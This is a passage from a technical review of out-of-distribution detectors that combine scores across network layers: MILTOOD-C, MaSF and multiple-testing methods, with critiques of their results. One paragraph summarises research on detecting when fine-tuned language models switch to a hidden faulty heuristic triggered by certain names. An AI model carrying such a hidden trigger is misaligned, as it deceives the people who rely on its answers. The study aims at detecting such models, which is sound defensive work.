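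One possible cause is a sign error. The paper prints the depth without a minus sign, so a higher value means a more typical input, and then takes the minimum over classes. If the code does the same, it scores each input against the class that input fits worst. The jump from 0.66 to 0.89 may therefore be due more to a faulty baseline than to the extra layers.

The gain with Mahalanobis distance is also uncertain. The last layer's average of 0.92 probably covers only English, because it matches the English figure and the tables of averages for the other three languages have no last-layer row. The isolation forest gets 0.95 in English, a gain of 0.03. But in a separate table of results by training dataset, the last layer ranges from 0.64 to 0.93 and averages about 0.80, compared with 0.93 for the isolation forest. That table omits Banking77, but one dataset can't raise an average from 0.80 to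 0.92. So the gain is either about 0.03 or about 0.13, depending on which table is right.

Only the isolation forest beats the last layer with all three base scores, perhaps partly because it isn't affected by differences in scale between layers. IRW depth is affected, because the layers with the largest scores dominate most of its random projections. This could explain why it works well on cosine similarities, which share a common range, and poorly on Mahalanobis distances. It doesn't explain the 0.82 for IRW depth applied to depth scores, which also share a common range.

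### How a combination can beat the best layer

The oracle layer is the best single layer for each pair of datasets, chosen using the test outliers. The isolation forest uses no outliers and scores slightly below the oracle with every base score. IRW depth on cosine similarities scores 0.99 and cosine similarity applied twice scores 0.98, both above the oracle's 0.97.

A combined score can beat the oracle because the oracle must use the same layer for every input in a test set. Suppose half the film reviews stand out at layer 3 because of their vocabulary, and the other half at layer 9 because of their topic. Each review scores four standard deviations above the ID mean at the layer where it stands out and has a typical ID score at the other. If the two layers' scores are independent and Gaussian, either layer alone has an AUROC of 0.75, since it separates half the reviews almost perfectly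 and does no better than chance on the rest. The sum of the two scores has an AUROC of 0.98.

A combination can also use the relationship between layers, which no single layer contains. In the two-layer example with a correlation of 0.8, layer 1 is the oracle layer for outliers centred on input B, at (2, −1), with an AUROC of 0.92. Mahalanobis distance on the score vector reaches 0.998 because it is sensitive to disagreement between the layers. For outliers centred on A, at (2, 2), the layers agree, and Mahalanobis distance reaches only 0.84, below the oracle's 0.92. Whether a combination beats the best layer therefore depends on the outliers, and an average of 0.99 over so many dataset pairs would mean that nearly all of them suited the rule.

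### Uneven results across dataset pairs

Results vary widely between pairs. The isolation forest's overall AUROC of 0.92 has a standard deviation of 0.13 across pairs and encoders. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, most results must be close to 1, with some much lower. Its FPR95 of 0.21 has a standard deviation of 0.31, which is larger than the average. For the last layer, the standard deviations are 0.17 for AUROC and 0.37 for FPR95.

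Some of this variation comes from the training data. With Mahalanobis distance as the base score, the isolation forest had an average AUROC of 1.00 for classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, but only 0.80 for Go-Emotions, 0.69 for sentiment in Spanish tweets and 0.66 for sentiment in German tweets. Tweets and online comments vary a lot in subject and style, which may make outliers stand out less.

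For the bank, the closest comparison with published results is MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests with 60 intents. The isolation forest improved on the last layer with every base score:

| Base score | Last layer | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| IRW depth | 0.71 | 0.85 |

But having many classes doesn't guarantee a gain. Darrin and colleagues also tested two more intent datasets, HINT3 and CLINC, which has 150 intents. With Mahalanobis distance, the isolation forest raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.90 on CLINC but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.68 on HINT3.

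The overall averages also mostly reflect results in English. Only 110 of the 176 listed pairs are English, but the published averages are most consistent with about 85% of the runs being in English. Most of the six encoders are English models, which would explain the imbalance. The isolation forest on Mahalanobis distances has an AUROC of 0.95 in English, 0.90 in German, 0.88 in French and 0.85 in Spanish.

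### One detector for all classes

Fitting one anomaly detector to all classes usually works worse than fitting one per class, but how much worse depends on the base score. For the isolation forest, pooling the classes lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.75 with Mahalanobis distance and from 0.94 to 0.84 with cosine similarity.

The AUROC of local outlier factor fell to 0.50 with every base score, but this probably reflects a technical failure. Its FPR95 was 0.99 or 1.00, with almost no variation between pairs. A detector that gives random scores has an FPR95 of 0.95, because it must flag 95% of all inputs to catch 95% of outliers. A detector that gave every input the same score would have an FPR95 of 1.00 and an AUROC of exactly 0.50. The result is therefore little evidence about whether pooling classes is a good idea.

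IRW depth is the exception. With depth as the base score, pooling raised the isolation forest from 0.89 to 0.91 and Mahalanobis distance from 0.81 to 0.93. The pooled Mahalanobis detector reached 0.99 in English, with an FPR95 of 0.03, but only 0.65 in German, 0.60 in French and 0.57 in Spanish. In each of those three languages, it scored lower than the version with one detector per class. Choosing the pooled version for its average score would therefore give a poor detector in three of the four languages.

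### Perfect averages outside English

With cosine similarity at both stages, the detector had an average AUROC of 1.00 and an FPR95 of 0.00 in French, Spanish and German, both with a standard deviation of 0.00.

| Rule, with cosine similarity as the base score | English | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Isolation forest | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
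| Mean of the layer scores | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

These results are hard to believe as reported. The French pairs set film reviews from the website Allociné against Amazon reviews of books, music and DVDs, so some reviews in the two datasets discuss films in similar ways. For classifiers trained on French tweets, cosine similarity on the last layer had an AUROC of just 0.63. To reach these averages, the two-stage detector must have separated nearly every such pair without error.

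The best overall result, from IRW depth on cosine similarities, is odd in a similar way. Its FPR95 averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.02 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.14 (rounding accounts for the difference), and they reach it only if 2% of them are 1 and the rest are 0. So the detector made almost no false alarms in about 98% of runs and flagged nearly every ID input in the rest. Its AUROC averages 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.07, which is what we would get if 2% of runs were at chance and the others were perfect.

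At least some of these failures may be the correct result. The benchmark pairs TREC with TREC-fine, which has the same questions with 50 labels instead of 6, so a good detector should score at chance on this pair in both directions. The two directions together make up roughly 1.5% of the runs if English has the weight estimated above. The detector may therefore have been perfect on nearly every pair where the two datasets contain different text. Real detectors are seldom this consistent, because some outliers are harder to detect than others.

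The results don't fit the simplest forms of leakage, where the test messages are also in the data the detector was fitted on. If the ID test messages were among the training embeddings, each would have a similarity of 1 to its own copy at every layer, and the plain mean of the layer scores would be perfect too. In French the mean got 0.89. If the test messages' score vectors were in the second-stage reference sets, cosine similarity would also perfectly separate score vectors made of Mahalanobis distances, but it got 0.74 on those in French. The cause could still be a subtler error or a real effect.

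The appendix also regroups the English AUROCs by outlier dataset instead of training dataset. Both groupings should have about the same overall average, since they contain the same pairs of datasets. But for the isolation forest on cosine similarities, the average is 0.93 by training dataset and 0.52 by outlier dataset. The French, Spanish and German tables have the same discrepancy. At least one set of tables must be wrong or measure something the paper doesn't describe.

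Several checks would settle most of this:

- Split the held-out ID messages in half and treat one half as outliers. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it isn't, the evaluation is faulty.
- Confirm that no test message, and no duplicate of one, appears in the data used to compute the base scores or the reference sets.
- Publish the result for every pair. The tables by dataset leave out both of the near-perfect combinations.
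- Compare texts of similar length and format. An IMDB review can run to several hundred words and a TREC question to ten, so a detector might separate them by length alone.

No one appears to have independently replicated the results on MILTOOD-C. Until someone does, the isolation forest's modest gains are safer to rely on than the 0.99, although the conflict between the tables affects both.

### Language models since 2025

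Single-layer detectors are still in use for text. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for applications built on language models, measures Mahalanobis distance at the second-to-last layer and takes the smaller of the distances to safe and unsafe prompts. *AP-OOD* (2026) tries to improve the distance by changing how the detector combines a text's tokens, rather than how it combines the model's layers.

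Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, did combine layers, in a test where the unusual inputs didn't come from another dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained names from one set and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained names from another. They fitted detectors on easy questions with names from the first set, then tested them on harder questions with new names from both sets. The detectors had to identify when the model was using the faulty rule.

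Combining layers usually beat the average single layer, but not always the best one. When Mistral classified cities by hemisphere, local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.73 at the average layer and 0.85 with the layers combined. When Llama did modular addition, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.87 at the average layer, 0.96 with the layers combined and 1.00 at layer 10.

Results depended more on the task than on the detection rule. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama over all tasks. Most detectors were close to perfect on arithmetic, but on sentiment the detectors for Llama averaged 0.53, even though the model had learned the faulty behaviour. The results of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor correlated at 0.97 across datasets and layers, so tasks that were hard for one were generally hard for the other. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such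 detectors may be useful where little is at stake but aren't reliable enough for high-stakes use.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) examined text length and outliers that score too low, two problems that could also affect MILTOOD-C. The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. For each text, Saghir computed nine features, most of which describe how the model's internal representation changes from layer to layer. The detector measured the Mahalanobis distance of these features from those of 200 to 250 normal texts. For comparison, Saghir adapted D²HScore, an earlier method that measures how spread out a text's token representations are and how they drift across layers.

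To control for length, Saghir grouped texts by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each group. The table shows AUROC before and after this matching.

| Anomalous texts | Adapted D²HScore, before | After | Distance on layer features, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
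| Toxic conversations | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Hate speech | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |

Matching texts by length removed almost all of the adapted D²HScore's success on spam and jailbreak prompts. It also changed which texts were in the test (only 30% of the spam data remained for the distance on layer features), so length may not explain the whole drop. The distance on layer features kept its good results but ranked toxic conversations and hate speech as more normal than the normal texts.

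The nine features did help somewhat to distinguish held-out hate speech from normal text. A classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644 using these features, while the distance had 0.444. The hate-speech texts' average feature values were further from the normal texts' centre than the normal texts' average values were, but the hate-speech texts were also much more alike, which reversed the ranking. For example, suppose a single feature is −3 or 3 for normal texts and 1 for all hate-speech texts. The hate-speech average is further from the centre at 0 than the normal average is, but every hate-speech text is closer to the centre than any normal text.

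When Saghir artificially spread out the hate-speech features to match those of the normal texts, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. This correction requires labelled outliers, so an engineer with only ID data can't apply it. The reversal doesn't occur on every dataset. Of ten further datasets, five had an AUROC clearly above chance, including 0.79 for the topic dataset DBpedia, and five were inconclusive. Saghir also reports that for intents and topics, which are closest to the bank's problem, distance at the last layer works better than the features that track changes across layers.

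## Converting layer scores to p-values in the MaSF detector

A Mahalanobis distance of 300 may be ordinary at one layer and extreme at another, so a raw layer score is hard to interpret without knowing how ID inputs score at that layer. Statistical testing replaces the score with a p-value, the probability that an ID input would score at least as high. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) introduces MaSF, an image detector that uses p-values at every stage and needs no outlier data.

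### P-values from held-out data

The engineer sets aside $n$ ID examples that played no part in training the classifier or fitting the base score, and computes their scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. A new input with score $s$ then has the empirical p-value

$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}.$$

Suppose the engineer has 99 such calibration scores from banking questions. If 49 of them are at least as high as a new message's score, the message's p-value is 50/100, or 0.5. If four are, it is 5/100, or 0.05. A film review that scores higher than all 99 gets 0.01, the lowest value possible.

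The added 1 counts the new input. If the new message is another banking question, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking (ignoring ties). A detector that flags p-values of 0.05 or less flags messages in the top five places, so it gives a false alarm on 5% of banking questions. Without the correction, a message in first place would have a p-value of 0 and the detector would flag it at any threshold, so a detector set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would actually have a rate of 1%.

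This argument holds for any shape of score distribution. It only requires the new ID score to be exchangeable with the calibration scores, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. Scores of training examples don't meet this condition because the classifier was fitted to those examples.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration scores, the actual rate is between about 2% and 9% for nine in ten sets. With 999, it is between about 4% and 6%.

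A p-value also depends on which ID examples the engineer compares the input with. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, rank each detected object only against ID objects in boxes of similar size. In their artificial example, ID scores are much higher for small boxes than for large ones, and outliers score slightly higher than ID objects of the same size. Replacing a single reference set with a separate one for each size raises the AUROC from 71% to 92%. If its base score depended on message length, the bank could similarly compare short messages only with short ID messages.

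### One scale for every layer

ID inputs' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer, whatever the base score's units. A p-value of 0.02 is therefore equally unusual for an ID input at layer 3 and layer 9. Dividing by the ID average, as Sastry and Oore do, equalises only the average across layers, whereas p-values equalise the whole distribution. Taking the logarithm of a layer's scores wouldn't change its p-values, because the ranking stays the same. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, use p-values for this reason to combine two scores from a generative model.

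However, the conversion discards how far an extreme score lies beyond the calibration scores. With 99 calibration scores, a film review that scores just above the highest and one that scores ten times the highest both get a p-value of 0.01. Finer p-values need more data, especially if each class has its own calibration set. For 77 intents, 99 scores per class would require 7,623 held-out messages.

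Nor do p-values show which layers detect outliers, since they are uniform for ID inputs at every layer.

### From channels to a final p-value

MaSF stands for Max-Simes-Fisher, after the three operations it applies in turn. For an image that the classifier assigns to class $c$, the detector works as follows:

1. In each channel $j$ of layer $\ell$, find the largest activation anywhere in the feature map.
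2. Compare this maximum with those of the class-$c$ training images in the same channel, which gives a p-value $p_{\ell,j}$.
3. Combine the p-values of a layer's $m_\ell$ channels by Simes' test.
4. Combine the layers by Fisher's method.
5. Compare the result with the results for held-out images of class $c$ to get a final p-value.

The channel p-values are two-sided, so unusually weak and unusually strong activations both give low p-values. With a distance, only large values would suggest an outlier, but Haroush and colleagues found that activations for images from other classes could fall on either side of a class's normal range.

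Simes' test sorts the p-values of a layer from smallest to largest, $p_{\ell,(1)} \le \dots \le p_{\ell,(m_\ell)}$, and computes

$$S_\ell = \min_{i} \; \frac{m_\ell}{i} \, p_{\ell,(i)}.$$

Four channels with p-values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.08, 0.06, 0.67 and 0.9 after multiplication, so $S_\ell = 0.06$. The factor $m_\ell$ allows for the number of channels, since the smallest of 500 p-values will usually be tiny even for an ID image. (The printed algorithm takes a maximum here, but the definition in the text is the minimum.)

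Fisher's method adds up logarithms:

$$T = -2 \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln S_\ell.$$

If the $L$ values are independent and uniform for ID inputs, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom, which can be used to convert $T$ into a p-value. MaSF's last step instead compares $T$ with its values for held-out images, so the false-alarm rate is right even if the layers are correlated.

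The guarantee requires held-out data only for this last step. The earlier steps can use the training images, because any bias this introduces affects the held-out images and new ID images alike.

The guarantee is weaker when the detector tests only the predicted class, because a misclassified ID image is compared with the wrong class. Haroush and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate is then at most

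$$\alpha \cdot \text{accuracy} + (1 - \text{accuracy}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen rate. For a classifier with 92% accuracy and $\alpha = 5\%$, the bound is 12.6%. The alternative is to compute a p-value for every class and use the largest, which keeps the rate at 5% or below but requires an outlier to look unusual for all classes.

### Few strong deviations or many weak ones

Simes' test and Fisher's method respond to different kinds of evidence. The table shows the p-value each gives in two cases, assuming independent tests.

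| P-values to combine | Simes | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| One of 100 is 0.0001, the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| All 12 are 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |

In the first case, Simes' test multiplies the one extreme p-value by 100 and ignores the others. Fisher's method adds all 100 logarithms, so random variation in the 99 ordinary channels hides the extreme one. In the second case, Simes' test finds nothing because no single p-value is extreme. But twelve independent p-values of 0.1 would be rare for an ID input, and Fisher's sum reflects this.

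Simes' test therefore suits a layer in which a few of several hundred channels react strongly to an outlier, while Fisher's method suits an outlier that looks slightly odd at many layers. Haroush and colleagues tried both tests for combining channels within a layer and for combining layers. They also compared summarizing each channel by its maximum with summarizing it by its average. The table gives the average share of outliers caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

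| Across channels | Across layers | Channel maximum | Channel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% | 80.1% |

The first row with channel maxima is MaSF. Its developers chose it from these eight versions by its results on the same benchmark they then used to compare it with other detectors, so its design depended on outliers, as Prototype Fusion's did. The effect is probably small, since the next-best versions were only 1.1 points behind, but MaSF's average lead over the Gram detector was not much larger than that.

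### Fisher's method on inputs A and B

In the two-layer example with Gaussian ID scores, a score of 2 has a one-sided p-value of 0.023, and a score of −1 has 0.841. For two p-values with product $P = p_1 p_2$, Fisher's combined p-value is simply

$$P \, (1 - \ln P).$$

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, at (2, 2) | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| Input B, at (2, −1) | 0.023 | 0.841 | 0.095 |

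At a 5% threshold, Fisher's method flags A and misses B, as averaging does. Both combined values assume independent layers, although the scores in the example have a correlation of 0.8. Fisher's method treats each p-value separately, so it can't detect that B's two scores are an unlikely pair.

Unlike an average, Fisher's method doesn't let a very low score at one layer cancel an unusually high one at another. If B's layer-2 score fell from −1 to −3, its mean would drop from 0.5 to −0.5 and it would look more typical than most ID inputs. Fisher's p-value would only rise from 0.095 to about 0.11, because a layer's p-value can't exceed 1 and the logarithm of a p-value near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum.

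### Comparison with the tuned Mahalanobis detector

Haroush and colleagues tested MaSF on the ResNet and DenseNet classifiers that Lee and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They omitted results for detectors tuned on real outliers, which they considered an unfair comparison. But because the classifiers are the same, we can place MaSF's AUROC, in percent, next to the one Lee and colleagues reported for the Mahalanobis detector fitted on outliers from the test dataset. These are the results for the ResNet:

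| ID data | Outliers | Mahalanobis, fitted on the same outliers | Gram detector | MaSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.4 | 96.0 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 98.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

Although MaSF uses no outliers for fitting, it matches or beats the tuned detector in five of the six rows. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it catches 99.0% of outliers with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, compared with 96.42% for the tuned detector. With CIFAR-100 and LSUN, MaSF catches 98.2% and the tuned detector catches 90.9%.

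The paper's own comparison uses the Mahalanobis detector fitted on adversarial images. The next table shows the percentage of outliers caught for each classifier, averaged over the three outlier datasets.

| Classifier | ID data | Mahalanobis, fitted on adversarial images | Gram detector | MaSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 98.4 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 94.1 | 91.6 |
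| DenseNet | SVHN | 99.1 | 93.0 | 95.5 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 56.3 | 90.7 | 94.7 |
| ResNet | SVHN | 97.7 | 94.9 | 99.3 |

Averaged over all 18 combinations, Mahalanobis distance scores 86.2%, the Gram detector 94.9% and MaSF 96.4%. MaSF's lead over the Gram detector comes almost entirely from the ResNets. On the DenseNets, the two average 95.2% and 95.1%. Haroush and colleagues suggest that the DenseNet's layers are more strongly correlated, which makes Fisher's sum vary more.

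The Mahalanobis results are less certain. For the Mahalanobis detector on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, Haroush and colleagues report AUROCs of 93.2% on SVHN, 76.9% on TinyImageNet and 66.2% on LSUN. These figures are close to those Kamoi and Kobayashi obtained when they repeated the adversarial fitting, but quite different from the original results.

### What each part contributes

MaSF uses its own base score, so the comparisons above don't show how much the p-values and Fisher's method contribute. In another experiment, Haroush and colleagues kept Mahalanobis distance as the base score, converted each layer's distance into a p-value and combined the p-values by Fisher's method. This version used no perturbation or adversarial images. It caught 86.7% of outliers on average, compared with 83.9% for the full Mahalanobis detector in the same table.

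The small difference in averages hides large changes. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the share of LSUN images caught rose from 38.4% to 90.1%, while the share of SVHN images fell from 66.5% to 22.9%. (The main comparison gives the full detector 56.6% and 41.9% on these two datasets, a discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.)

Using a separate covariance for each class reduced all three CIFAR-100 ResNet results to 0.0%. The ResNet's deepest layers have 512 channels, more than the 500 training images in each class.

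Using many layers helped much more. When Haroush and colleagues limited MaSF to a single layer, the best one caught 64.7% of outliers on average, compared with 96.4% for all layers. They only tried single layers at the end of the network, so an earlier layer might have done better.

They also examined the components of the Gram detector's base score. Row sums of the Gram matrix caught 54.6% of outliers when used directly, and 89.3% when the score measured how far the sums fell outside their normal range. Replacing the row sums with channel maxima raised this to 91.7%. The comparison with the normal range thus seems to matter more than the Gram matrix, which requires the most computation.

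### Similar outliers and other weaknesses

On a wider set of outliers that included sketches, handwritten digits and random noise, MaSF caught 88.5% on average and the Gram detector caught 88.3%, while a detector using the highest softmax probability caught 51.4%.

The order reversed for outliers that resemble the training data. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, the highest softmax probability detected 17.6% of the outliers, the Gram detector 9.6% and MaSF 5.7%. MaSF is designed to flag 5% of in-distribution images, so it flagged these outliers hardly more often. With the same ResNet, MaSF detected all random-noise images, while the highest softmax probability detected only 3.4%.

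CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have similar textures, so most of the p-values that Fisher's method combines are uninformative for this pair. Haroush and colleagues tried giving the last layer more weight in the sum. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, a weight of 25% on that layer raised the share of outliers the ResNet detector caught from 32.4% to 41.8%, but lowered the average on the main benchmark from 96.4% to 94.2%.

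With half the weight on the last layer, the CIFAR-100 ResNet detector caught no outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate because the p-values were too coarse to separate outliers from in-distribution images. The last layer has 100 channels, one for each class. With 500 training images per class, a channel's p-value can't fall much below 0.002, and Simes' test multiplies it by 100 if no other channel has a small p-value. The layer's combined p-value is then about 0.2, however extreme the channel's score is.

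*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) raises a more basic objection to MaSF and similar detectors. A network trained to classify may discard information that would identify an outlier, and no method of combining its layers can then recover that information.

The benchmark results used training images even in the last step, so Haroush and colleagues tested the guarantee on false alarms separately. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they used 800 held-out images per class for the last step and another 200 to check the p-values, which were close to uniform. Detection averaged 98.1% over the twelve combinations, the same as with training images. They left out CIFAR-100 because it had too few held-out images per class.

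Haroush and colleagues tested only image classifiers. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) applied MaSF to RoBERTa text classifiers, using the embeddings after layer normalisation. They wanted to check whether texts with some words masked were still in-distribution for the model. This shows that the method can run on text, but not how well it would detect a film review among banking questions.

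### Running cost

Haroush and colleagues measured how long each detector takes to compute its scores for one image, using MobileNet-V2, a small image classifier, on a 2080 Ti graphics card. Classifying the image took 12.4 milliseconds.

| Detector | Time per image (ms) | Relative to classification |
|---|---|---|
| MaSF | 11.6 | 0.93 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 28.7 | 2.3 |
| Gram detector | 393.6 | 31.6 |

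MaSF is about 34 times faster than the Gram detector, but running it after the classifier still nearly doubles the total time. The MaSF timing excludes looking up the p-values, and the Mahalanobis timing excludes the slow perturbation step.

MaSF mainly finds the maximum in each channel and sorts the results, so using fewer channels should reduce its computation proportionally. With a random 10% of the channels in each layer, it detected 95.2% of outliers on the main benchmark, compared with 96.4% with all of them. This suggests that more than a few channels react to an outlier, since a random tenth would often miss a small group. Simes' test may do better than Fisher's method within a layer because the channels are strongly correlated, another reason that Haroush and colleagues mention.

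## Testing many layers at once

Suppose the bank's engineer computes a p-value at each of twelve layers and flags a message if any of them is 0.05 or less. Each layer alone gives a false alarm on 5% of banking questions. If the layers are independent, a banking question passes all twelve tests with probability $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$, so the detector flags 46% of banking questions. Correlation lowers this rate, because correlated layers tend to give false alarms on the same messages. With Gaussian scores and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of layers, the detector flags about 16% of banking questions, which is still three times the intended rate.

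The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of layers. With twelve layers and a 5% limit, the detector flags a message only if its smallest p-value is at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042. The chance that at least one of twelve events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% however the layers depend on each other. But if the layers have a correlation of 0.8, the actual rate is about 2%, and the detector misses outliers it could have caught while staying within the 5% limit.

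### When adding scores fails

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which adding two scores leaves almost no power to detect outliers. The scores are independent and standard Gaussian for ID inputs, and the outliers are centred on (1, −1). The shifts cancel, so the sum has the same distribution for outliers as for ID inputs. A detector that uses the sum and flags 5% of ID inputs therefore also flags 5% of outliers, even if the outliers are centred on (3, −3).

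Their alternative sorts the two p-values and flags the input if the smaller is at most $\alpha/2$ or the larger is at most $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the intended false-alarm rate. For two scores this is Simes' test. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the two rules catch the following shares of outliers:

| Outliers centred on | Sum | Ordered p-values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 5% | 17% |
| (3, −3) | 5% | 85% |
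| (1, 1) | 41% | 32% |

Testing the ordered p-values detects at least as many outliers as the better of the two scores would alone at half the allowed false-alarm rate. Summing the scores has no such guarantee, but it does better when both scores rise together, as Magesh and colleagues acknowledge.

### Ordered p-values under any dependence

For $K$ scores, Magesh and colleagues compute each p-value from held-out ID examples, with the added 1 that counts the new input. (Statisticians call these conformal p-values.) They sort them as $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(K)}$ and flag the input if, for at least one $i$,

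$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{K} \cdot \frac{\alpha}{C(K)}, \qquad C(K) = (1 + \varepsilon) \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{j}.$$

Without the divisor $C(K)$, this would again be Simes' test, which keeps its false-alarm rate if the scores are independent, or Gaussian with positive correlations, but not under every form of dependence. The sum in $C(K)$, about 3.1 for twelve scores, maintains the rate under the other forms of dependence. The factor $1 + \varepsilon$ allows for the finite number of calibration examples.

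These divisors make the test strict. With twelve scores, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the detector flags a message if its smallest p-value is at most 0.00067 or if all twelve are at most 0.0081. With only 99 calibration examples, no p-value can be lower than 0.01, so the detector would never flag anything.

Magesh and colleagues also give a Bonferroni version with the same kind of guarantee. It flags an input if at least one p-value is at most $\alpha / ((1+\varepsilon)K)$, or 0.0021 here. The ordered version allows larger p-values only when at least four of the twelve are small.

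### What the theorem guarantees

MaSF's false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so a detector built from one particular set may have a higher rate. Magesh and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the detector built from that set has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, whatever the dependence between the scores.

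The proof assumes that the calibration examples are independent draws from the ID distribution and that neither the classifier nor the base scores were fitted on them. It also assumes that the scores are continuous, so ties don't occur, and that the calibration set is large enough. The required size has no simple formula, but for twelve layers, $\alpha = 5\%$, $\delta = 10\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, it is about 24,000 examples. A larger $\varepsilon$ reduces this number but makes the thresholds stricter.

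The experiments don't fully meet these conditions. Magesh and colleagues took 5,000 calibration images from the classifiers' training datasets. They didn't use these images to fit the base scores, but the pre-trained classifiers had presumably been trained on them.

In their tests with a ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the measured false-alarm rates nevertheless stayed below the theoretical bound. The ResNet's rate on SVHN came close to the bound, which is a little surprising because thresholds this strict should normally keep it well below. The classifier may make its training images look more typical than new ones, which would give new ID images p-values that are too low.

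### Results with eleven scores

For the ResNet, Magesh and colleagues combined eleven scores: Mahalanobis distances from five layers, Gram deviations from five layers, and the energy score, which measures how large the logits are overall. For the DenseNet, they used four layers instead of five, which gave nine scores. The table gives the percentage of outliers caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

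| Classifier | Outliers | Mahalanobis, second-to-last layer | Gram, summed over layers | Energy | All scores, ordered p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | SVHN | 82.8 | 96.0 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 85.5 | 92.3 | 76.8 | 97.0 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 93.0 | 90.0 | 42.4 | 94.6 |
| DenseNet | ImageNet | 82.8 | 80.0 | 94.9 | 97.2 |

The combination is also more consistent across the four outlier datasets and both classifiers. It detected 94.6% to 98.0% of the outliers, while the energy score detected 42.4% to 96.9%.

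Which layers gave useful scores depended on the outliers. In the ResNet, the Mahalanobis distances at layers 2, 3 and 5 often detected ImageNet and LSUN images but seldom detected the house numbers in SVHN, for which layer 4 was more useful. A layer chosen by testing on LSUN could therefore have been the wrong one for SVHN.

Much of the gain comes from having more information rather than from the ordered p-values. The Gram scores allow a direct comparison, because Magesh and colleagues combined the same layers both by summing and by ordering p-values. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the two rules never differed by more than half a percentage point. With SVHN, ordering was better by up to 3 points. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it was much worse:

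| Outliers | Gram, summed | Gram, ordered p-values |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 71.6% | 58.5% |
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 74.4% |
| LSUN | 78.4% | 66.6% |
| iSUN | 83.2% | 53.7% |

Magesh and colleagues also conclude that naive averaging works poorly, but their averaging rule is a majority vote, which flags an input if at least half the scores exceed their own thresholds. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 81.1% of SVHN images, compared with 97.1% for ordered p-values. Because a vote doesn't account for how far each score exceeds its threshold, this result is weak evidence about averaging rescaled scores.

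Their Bonferroni version came closer to the ordered version. It caught fewer outliers in nearly every combination, but the gap was never more than 3.5 points.

### How dependence changes the p-value of input A

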